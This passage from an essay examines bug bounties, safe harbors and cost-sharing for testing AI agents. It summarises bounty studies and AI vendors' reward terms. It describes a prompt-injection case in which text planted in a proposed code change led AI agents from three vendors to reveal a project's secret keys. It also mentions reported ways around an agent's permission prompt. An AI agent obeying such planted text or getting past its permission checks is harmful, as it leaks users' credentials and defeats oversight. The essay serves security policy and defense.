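Two of these terms have drawbacks for vendors. A fixed publication date takes away their control over timing, and an outside reviewer could rule against them. Vendors will also find it hard to get their suppliers' consent, especially small vendors that depend on a large cloud company. If a supplier refuses, the vendor should say plainly that the supplier's software is off limits.

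Security teams reasonably object that attackers could use such broad protection as an excuse. Someone caught inside a company's network could claim to be a researcher who had not yet written the report. A competitor could register as a tester, follow the visible rules and quietly study the product for months. Defenders would also waste time deciding whether each alarm came from a legitimate tester.

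Registration before the test addresses much of this problem. The tester gives a name, the accounts and addresses it will use, and the products it intends to attack. Anyone who registers only after being caught gets no protection. Anthropic's rule that testers label their traffic already helps identify them, but an attacker can fake a label, so defenders should check it against the list of registered testers. Logs would then show whether the tester stayed within the registered limits. None of the terms above protects theft, extortion or the sale of a flaw.

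Registration is weaker against industrial espionage, because a dishonest competitor's engineers can follow the rules while learning about the product, and logs don't capture what they remember. But that competitor can already buy an ordinary account under another name and study the product without reporting any flaws. A safe harbor gives it little that it can't get now, and requires it to identify itself.

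## Whether bug bounties and other rewards pay for this work

A safe harbor lowers the risk of testing, but somebody still has to pay for the testers' time. Independent researchers are usually paid through bug bounties. Most of the research on what companies get for their bounties, which spans more than a decade, describes people hunting for bugs in their spare time, before AI tools could do much of the searching. Companies that test each other's software are in a different position because even a large bounty is small compared with their payroll.

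### What the money bought

*An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) examined three years of bounties for two web browsers. Google had spent about $580,000 on 501 bounties for Chrome, and Mozilla about $570,000 on 190 for Firefox, which is under $200,000 a year each. The bounties accounted for 28% of the patched flaws in Chrome's security advisories and 24% of those in Firefox's. According to SecurityWeek, the study found that such programmes were two to hundreds of times more cost-effective than hiring expert researchers.

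Bounties are cheap partly because vendors pay only when someone finds a flaw. Most people rewarded by either browser's programme received only one reward, and few could have lived on the income. A company that assigns salaried engineers to a rival's product also pays for the weeks in which they find nothing.

Rewards are only part of what a bug bounty programme costs a vendor. *Hacking for good* (Sridhar and Ng, 2021) cites an estimate that the average public programme costs $85,000 a year, but notes that this excludes platform fees, management and the staff time spent sorting reports.

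It is harder to establish whether higher rewards bring in more reports. *An Empirical Study Of Web Vulnerability Discovery Ecosystems* (Zhao, Grossklags and Liu, 2015) compared programmes on HackerOne and on Wooyun, a Chinese bounty platform that has since closed. On HackerOne, a programme whose expected reward was $100 higher received about three more reports a month, according to the study as quoted in *The Rules of Engagement for Bug Bounty Programs*. This is only a correlation, and companies that pay well may attract hunters for other reasons.

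Sridhar and Ng used HackerOne's internal records from August 2014 to January 2020, with more than 3,800 monthly observations of programmes, to study how rewards affect the number of valid reports. Companies may raise rewards when reports decline, which can make a simple comparison misleading, so they used statistical methods meant to separate cause from effect. They estimated that raising rewards by 10% brings only 1% to 2% more valid reports (an elasticity of 0.1 to 0.2). The estimate does not account for how serious the reports were. Ng also worked for HackerOne, which benefits from the conclusion that companies with little money can still run a useful programme.

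Google's data suggest that the seriousness of a bug makes a big difference. In July 2024 Google raised its top reward from $31,337 to $101,010. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) compared the 18 months before the change with the six months after.

| Type of flaw | Per month before | Per month after | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All flaws | About 37 | About 50 | 0.21 |
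| Flaws in Google's most important systems | 0.33 | 3.33 | 7.24 |
| Reports of exceptional quality | 1.50 | 5.66 | 2.16 |

The overall figure is close to Sridhar and Ng's, but flaws in the most important systems became ten times as common, rising from six in 18 months (0.33 a month) to 20 in six months (3.33 a month). These counts are small, and the plausible range for that elasticity runs from 2.2 to 32. Google's average payment per flaw also rose by 76% in two programmes that kept their old reward tables, so something besides the new prices was changing.

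The result is still useful to a vendor with a limited budget. On these figures, each additional flaw in the most important systems cost Google roughly $17,600 in rewards, which is very little for a company of its size. Much of the gain came from experienced hunters who turned to harder targets and from a small group of productive newcomers. Some of these hunters may have left other companies' programmes, because Google was the only large company to raise its rewards in that period. If every AI company raised its rewards at the same time, each would probably gain less.

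### Why hunters move on

Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, examined why bug hunters leave programmes. In 35 public HackerOne programmes, discoveries peaked within weeks of the launch and then tailed off. As a hunter found more flaws (k) in the same programme, the cumulative reward grew as k^1.40, but the probability of finding another flaw fell as k^−1.85, so the expected payoff fell as k^−0.45. By the tenth flaw, it was about 35% of what it had been at the first. Over all programmes together, the expected payoff rose slightly, so hunters have an incentive to keep switching programmes.

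Maillart and colleagues explain this by differences in skill and habits of mind. Each person can see only certain flaws in a product, and has little left to find after reporting them. A programme therefore gains more from new people than from more hours by the same people. In their data, twice as many researchers found slightly more than twice as many flaws. This is one of the better arguments for cross-company red teaming, since a rival's engineers have built a similar product and know different ways it can fail.

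Maillart and colleagues also found that, for each new programme launched in a month, every existing programme received on average a little over one fewer report that month. Sridhar and Ng found no significant effect of this kind in their larger dataset. They objected that companies may start programmes because existing ones are receiving plenty of reports. But that would make launches and reports rise together, which would hide the loss Maillart and colleagues found rather than create it. The two studies still conflict, so the owner of a small agent framework can't be sure that its bug hunters will stay when a famous company opens a programme.

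Hunters' own accounts only partly match the price studies. For *Bug Hunters’ Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty* (2023), Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues asked 56 hunters to list what mattered to them, had 159 rate the resulting 54 factors, and interviewed 24. Money and the chance to learn were the most important benefits, while reputation ranked near the bottom. Scope, meaning which products a hunter may test, did most to distinguish one programme from another. Hunters complained most about vendors who didn't answer or who disputed a flaw's severity.

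Sridhar and Ng concluded from the low elasticity that hunters care mainly about things other than money. The survey suggests that hunters may instead want the money but be unable to find many more flaws when rewards rise. Either way, a vendor may gain more from responding to reports than from modestly raising rewards. It also needs a channel for receiving them. In a survey that Sridhar and Ng cite, nearly a quarter of 1,698 leading hunters had kept a flaw to themselves because the company had no disclosure policy, and many of the AI vendors that Piao and colleagues studied had no reporting channel at all.

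### What AI companies pay for

Bounties for AI products have grown quickly. HackerOne's *Hacker-Powered Security Report* counts 1,121 programmes that covered AI or had received a valid AI report in the year to June 2025, up 270%. Valid AI reports rose by 210% and payments for them by 339%, so the average payment rose by about 40%. About a third of the additional reports concerned issues such as misuse or bad output, which many security teams would not call vulnerabilities.

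OpenAI's safety bounty pays up to $7,500. SecurityWeek reports that the top award requires a severe, consistently reproducible problem and clear recommended fixes, and that OpenAI decides the amount. The programme covers Codex, the Atlas browser and connectors, among other products. It excludes jailbreaks, though OpenAI sometimes runs private contests for particular dangers, such as biological ones.

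OpenAI's rule that a hijacking attack must work at least half the time saves its staff from spending days trying to reproduce a fluke. But it also excludes some attacks that criminals could use. Suppose planted text hijacks an agent one time in five. If ten agents read it independently, the chance that it hijacks at least one is 89%. Under a better rule, researchers would report the number of attempts and successes, and OpenAI would pay according to the harm the attack could cause.

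Some of the terms that Anthropic published for its public bounty in May 2026 give hunters little reason to examine the places where products meet:

- A report that leads Anthropic only to add a warning to its documentation may earn $100.
- A flaw that a third party repairs, with Anthropic coordinating, may also earn $100.
- Anthropic treats flaws in its GitHub automation as "non-core" unless they affect a core product.
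- Reports of ways around Claude Code's permission prompt are welcome, but Anthropic expects to close many as duplicates while it works on a general repair.

The terms do not mention MCP connectors, so a bug hunter who finds a flaw in somebody else's connector can't tell whether Anthropic would pay for the report.

Google pays for reports of flaws in its agents through its Vulnerability Rewards Program. The maximum reward of $101,010 applies to systems whose failure would have global effects, and a flaw in a developer tool can earn far less.

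Microsoft has gone furthest in paying for flaws found in other people's code. In *Evolving our approach to coordinated security research* (2025), it extended its bounties to any critical flaw with a direct, demonstrable effect on its online services, whether the faulty code belongs to Microsoft, another company or an open-source project. The bounties cover new services from the day of release. Microsoft also promised to do "whatever it takes" to get such flaws repaired.

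By the following summer, according to ITPro's *Microsoft forks out record-breaking sums with expanded bug bounty program*, the change had brought in more than 300 additional reports and cost more than $800,000. That is about 4% of what Microsoft paid in bounties that year. The policy still excludes some flaws in AI tooling. A flaw in an agent framework qualifies if it endangers one of Microsoft's online services, but not if it endangers only developers' laptops.

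### One kind of flaw, three vendors

The gap between a flaw's severity and the reward paid for it was especially wide in a case that became public in April 2026. Security researcher Aonan Guan describes it in *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026). Guan first found that text in a proposed code change could make an Anthropic agent on GitHub reveal the project's secret keys. Guan then worked with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University to find the same weakness in agents from Google and GitHub.

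| Product | Vendor's response | Bounty |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review | Rated it critical, blocked one command and added a warning | $100 |
| Google's Gemini CLI Action | Accepted the report | $1,337 |
| GitHub's Copilot Agent | Closed the report, then reopened it after further proof | $500 |

The three payments total $1,937. The Next Web reports that none of the vendors issued a CVE or published an advisory. Anthropic received the report in October 2025 and raised the severity rating from 9.3 to 9.4 out of 10 before paying. Its payment matches the amount its later terms offer for a documentation change.

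Anthropic told Guan that the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". Some projects were also safe from outsiders, because GitHub by default withholds secrets from changes that strangers propose. These facts justify paying less than for a flaw that affects every user, but they only weakly justify paying $100 for a flaw that the vendor itself rates as critical. Guan also says that blocking one command left another way to get the same keys.

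GitHub's response shows why hunters complain about communication. It first said that the problem was known and posed no significant risk, and that staff could not reproduce it. Guan then reverse-engineered the product's code and showed that GitHub had built filters to prevent this kind of theft. GitHub reopened the report and paid, but still called the problem an architectural limitation that it was exploring ways to reduce.

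The money alone is not enough reason to do this work. After the first $100 reward, Guan knew what such findings paid and still tested two more products. Guan's page also mentions press coverage of earlier research, so publicity may have been part of the reward, despite what bug hunters told Akgul and colleagues about reputation. A researcher who needed the income would have tested something else, and the makers of similar agents would have learned about the weakness later or not at all.

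### Reports that cost almost nothing to write

Convincing bug reports used to take hours to write, which discouraged people from submitting baseless ones for bounties, but AI has removed that deterrent. ITPro quotes Seth Larson, who sorts security reports for open-source projects, on a rise in "extremely low-quality, spammy, and LLM-hallucinated security reports". In early 2026, Stenberg closed curl's bounty after dozens of reports that identified no concrete vulnerability.

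Even a modest reward can attract many worthless reports. Suppose a project pays $500 for a valid flaw, and an AI-written report costs $1 to produce and has a 1% chance of being right. The sender expects to earn $5 for each dollar spent, so it makes sense to send as many reports as possible, and a higher reward would strengthen that incentive. If a maintainer needs an hour to check each report and an hour is worth $50, the project spends $5,000 on labour, plus the $500 bounty, for every real flaw it finds this way.

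With a refundable deposit of $5, the sender of the same report would lose a little money. The deposit would also put off some honest beginners, and projects would have to handle the payments. Programs more often demand proof. Anthropic's terms require hunters to validate every flaw and supply a working demonstration, and allow the company to close false or theoretical reports written by AI. A demonstration is much quicker to check than an argument. But AI can also write convincing demonstrations of trivial problems, and requiring reports to be valid does not reduce the number of correct ones.

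Large vendors have so far paid for the increase in reports. eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million as Researcher Participation Surges* attributes to AI a sharp rise in the number of reports Microsoft received in the first half of 2026. Over the year to June, Microsoft paid more than $20 million to 562 researchers for 2,531 eligible reports, up from $17 million to 344 researchers the year before. The average paid to each researcher fell from about $49,000 to about $36,000.

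These changes undermine several of the older findings. The estimates showing that higher rewards bring in few extra reports come from a time when hunters' hours limited how much searching could be done. Even Wang and colleagues' data stop in December 2024. If an agent can search all night, a higher reward may bring in many more reports, both good and bad. The cost comparison with hired staff is also out of date, because reading the reports makes up a growing share of a programme's expense.

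Maillart and colleagues' argument for large crowds also needs re-examining, because it relies on each person thinking differently. A thousand hunters who run the same model on the same code will find many of the same flaws, and most programmes pay only the first person to report each one. Hunters also have less need to choose between programmes if their agents can watch all of them. But a new model can find flaws that earlier hunters missed in old code, so an ageing programme may become productive again each time a better model comes out.

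Bug bounty hunters will probably keep complaining about slow answers and disputed ratings, since vendors now have more reports to answer. Hunters may also keep responding strongly to high rewards for the hardest flaws, at least while finding those flaws still takes expert work.

### What moves a company

Companies seldom compete for these rewards, and OpenAI generally doesn't seek other vendors' bounties. Two engineers who spend a month on a rival's agent cost their employer far more than a $7,500 bounty. Accepting a bounty can also mean accepting its secrecy rules, which wouldn't be worth it for a team with a fixed disclosure deadline.

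A company usually has reasons to test other than rewards. It may use the software itself, or want to show customers what its security products can do. The results may also help it fix its own agent. Of these reasons, only its own use of the software leads it to focus on software that many companies depend on, and even then it may prefer to let someone else do the testing.

Suppose firms A and B build their agents on the same open-source framework. A thorough test costs $150,000. Without one, each firm expects to lose $200,000 to attacks. If either firm runs the test, it finds the flaws, the maintainers fix them, and both firms are safe.

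| | B tests | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | Each pays $150,000 | A pays $150,000, B pays nothing |
| A waits | A pays nothing, B pays $150,000 | Each expects to lose $200,000 |

Either firm would benefit from paying for the test alone, but each would rather the other paid, and neither knows what the other will do. If A thinks B will test with probability q, waiting costs A an average of (1 − q) × $200,000. That equals the $150,000 cost of testing when q is 25%. If each firm tests with that probability, the chance that neither does is 0.75 × 0.75, or 56%.

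The chance that nobody tests rises with the number of firms, because each has more reason to expect that another will do it. With ten firms in the same position, the chance is 73%. A popular framework can therefore go untested even though many rich companies use it.

The outcome changes if one firm has much more at stake. If A would lose $1 million and B only $100,000, A always tests and B never does. This fits Microsoft's decision to pay for flaws in outside code that its services depend on. Smaller users of that code benefit without paying, which is unfair to Microsoft but good for security.

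### Ways to share the cost

A pooled fund would let A and B pay $75,000 each. B may hold back in the hope that A will pay for everything, so the pledges should bind only if both sign. B then has to compare paying $75,000 with an average cost of $150,000 if the waiting continues. A third firm may use the framework without contributing, but A and B should still go ahead as long as the test is worth $75,000 to each of them.

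Techzoom's *Bug Bounty Program of Last Resort* (2021) proposed a large programme that would buy flaws at competitive prices, and argued that it would cost little compared with the losses from cybercrime. Buying flaws made more sense when they were hard to find. At $1,000 each, Anthropic's candidate flaws alone would cost a fund about $38 million, and most would still be unrepaired.

HackerOne's *The Wolves of Vuln Street* describes research that found that paying for tools and techniques used up attackers' stock of unknown flaws more efficiently than paying for the flaws themselves. For A and B, that could mean paying for a test system that reruns on each new version of the framework.

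The fund could also hire auditors. Trail of Bits' *On Bounties and Boffins* (2019) considers proposals to improve bounties by inviting only the best hunters, raising their rewards with each find and paying them even if they find nothing. It observes that this differs little from asking a consulting firm for an audit. Trail of Bits sells audits, but the point is sound. Paying people to search gets careful work done on code that may turn out to be fine, and that work is valuable to A and B because they learn that they can rely on the code.

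**Reciprocal commitments** let companies split the testing without a shared bank account. Company A could test this version of the framework and Company B the next, at an average cost of $75,000 each. But a company that tests carefully and finds nothing looks the same as one that hardly tried, so both should publish which version they examined, how many hours they spent and which tools they used.

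The same idea can cover the firms' own agents. If A's test of B's agent costs $150,000 and saves B $200,000, A loses money unless B tests A's agent in return. An exchange on those terms leaves each firm $50,000 better off. But each firm could gain as much by testing its own agent at the same price, so the exchange is worthwhile only if a rival finds problems that the firm's own team would miss. Maillart and colleagues' work suggests that a rival would, at least while the two teams don't rely on the same model.

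**Public credit** offsets part of the cost of testing. If good publicity is worth $50,000 to the tester, the effective cost of a test falls to $100,000, and the chance that neither firm does one drops from 56% to 25%. Credit costs vendors nothing and usually appears in a CVE entry or an advisory. In the three-vendor case, the researchers had to supply most of the publicity themselves. Credit does little to encourage dull work, however, because a careful test that finds no flaws doesn't lead to a conference talk.

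**Customer requirements** can work even when the firms don't trust each other. If large customers refuse to buy from a firm that can't show it has paid for a test of the framework, and each firm would lose more than $150,000 in profit as a result, waiting is always the worse choice. If customers accept a joint report, the firms have a strong reason to split the bill. If each customer insists on its own audit, both firms pay in full and the maintainers receive two sets of findings. A requirement can also become a form that somebody fills in once a year, so customers should ask for the report itself and the list of repairs.

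Paid repair matters because a test protects nobody until somebody fixes the flaws it found. Suppose the framework's volunteers only have time to fix flaws that account for half of the expected losses. The test now saves A $100,000 and costs $150,000, so neither firm does it. If A can get everything repaired for a further $20,000, it spends $170,000 to avoid a loss of $200,000, and the test is worthwhile again. Paying for repair therefore increases the amount of testing and helps maintainers deal with the results. Most bounties, by contrast, pay the finder and leave the maintainer with the repair work.

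None of these remedies works if the tester patches only its own copy of the framework and doesn't report the flaw. Any agreement to share costs should therefore require the tester to send every finding to the maintainers immediately.

### Disclosure as marketing

Critics say companies publish flaws to advertise themselves, and some companies certainly gain from it. OpenAI's credit line puts its Aardvark agent's name in other projects' security notices. Anthropic's totals advertise what Claude can do, and Google's do the same for Big Sleep. Vendors also promote themselves when they announce record bounty payments.

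A flaw is just as real when the company that finds it has a commercial motive. Publicity was part of the reason for the test in the example above, and without that incentive, users would benefit from such tests less often. A company with no customers to impress may have no reason to spend $150,000 testing another company's framework.

Marketing affects what companies look for and how they describe it. A large bug count makes a better headline than a few important fixes, so a company has a reason to count trivial bugs and to prefer its own severity rating to the maintainer's. It also has a reason to choose famous targets. The framework that A and B depend on may be obscure outside the industry, in which case credit for testing it has little marketing value.

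Readers can allow for this if the company publishes enough. An announcement should give the maintainer's severity rating, how many reports proved wrong or trivial, and how many flaws were fixed. It should say which products the company tested without finding anything, and whether it tested its own. It should come after the fix or on a date set in advance, so that the company can't time it to coincide with a rival's product launch.

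Vendors can hide bad news in the same way. A company that pays a bounty for a critical flaw and publishes no advisory keeps its customers from learning about the flaw, and the bounty may also have bought the finder's silence. Critics who want finders to publish their failures should also expect vendors to publish the flaws they paid for.
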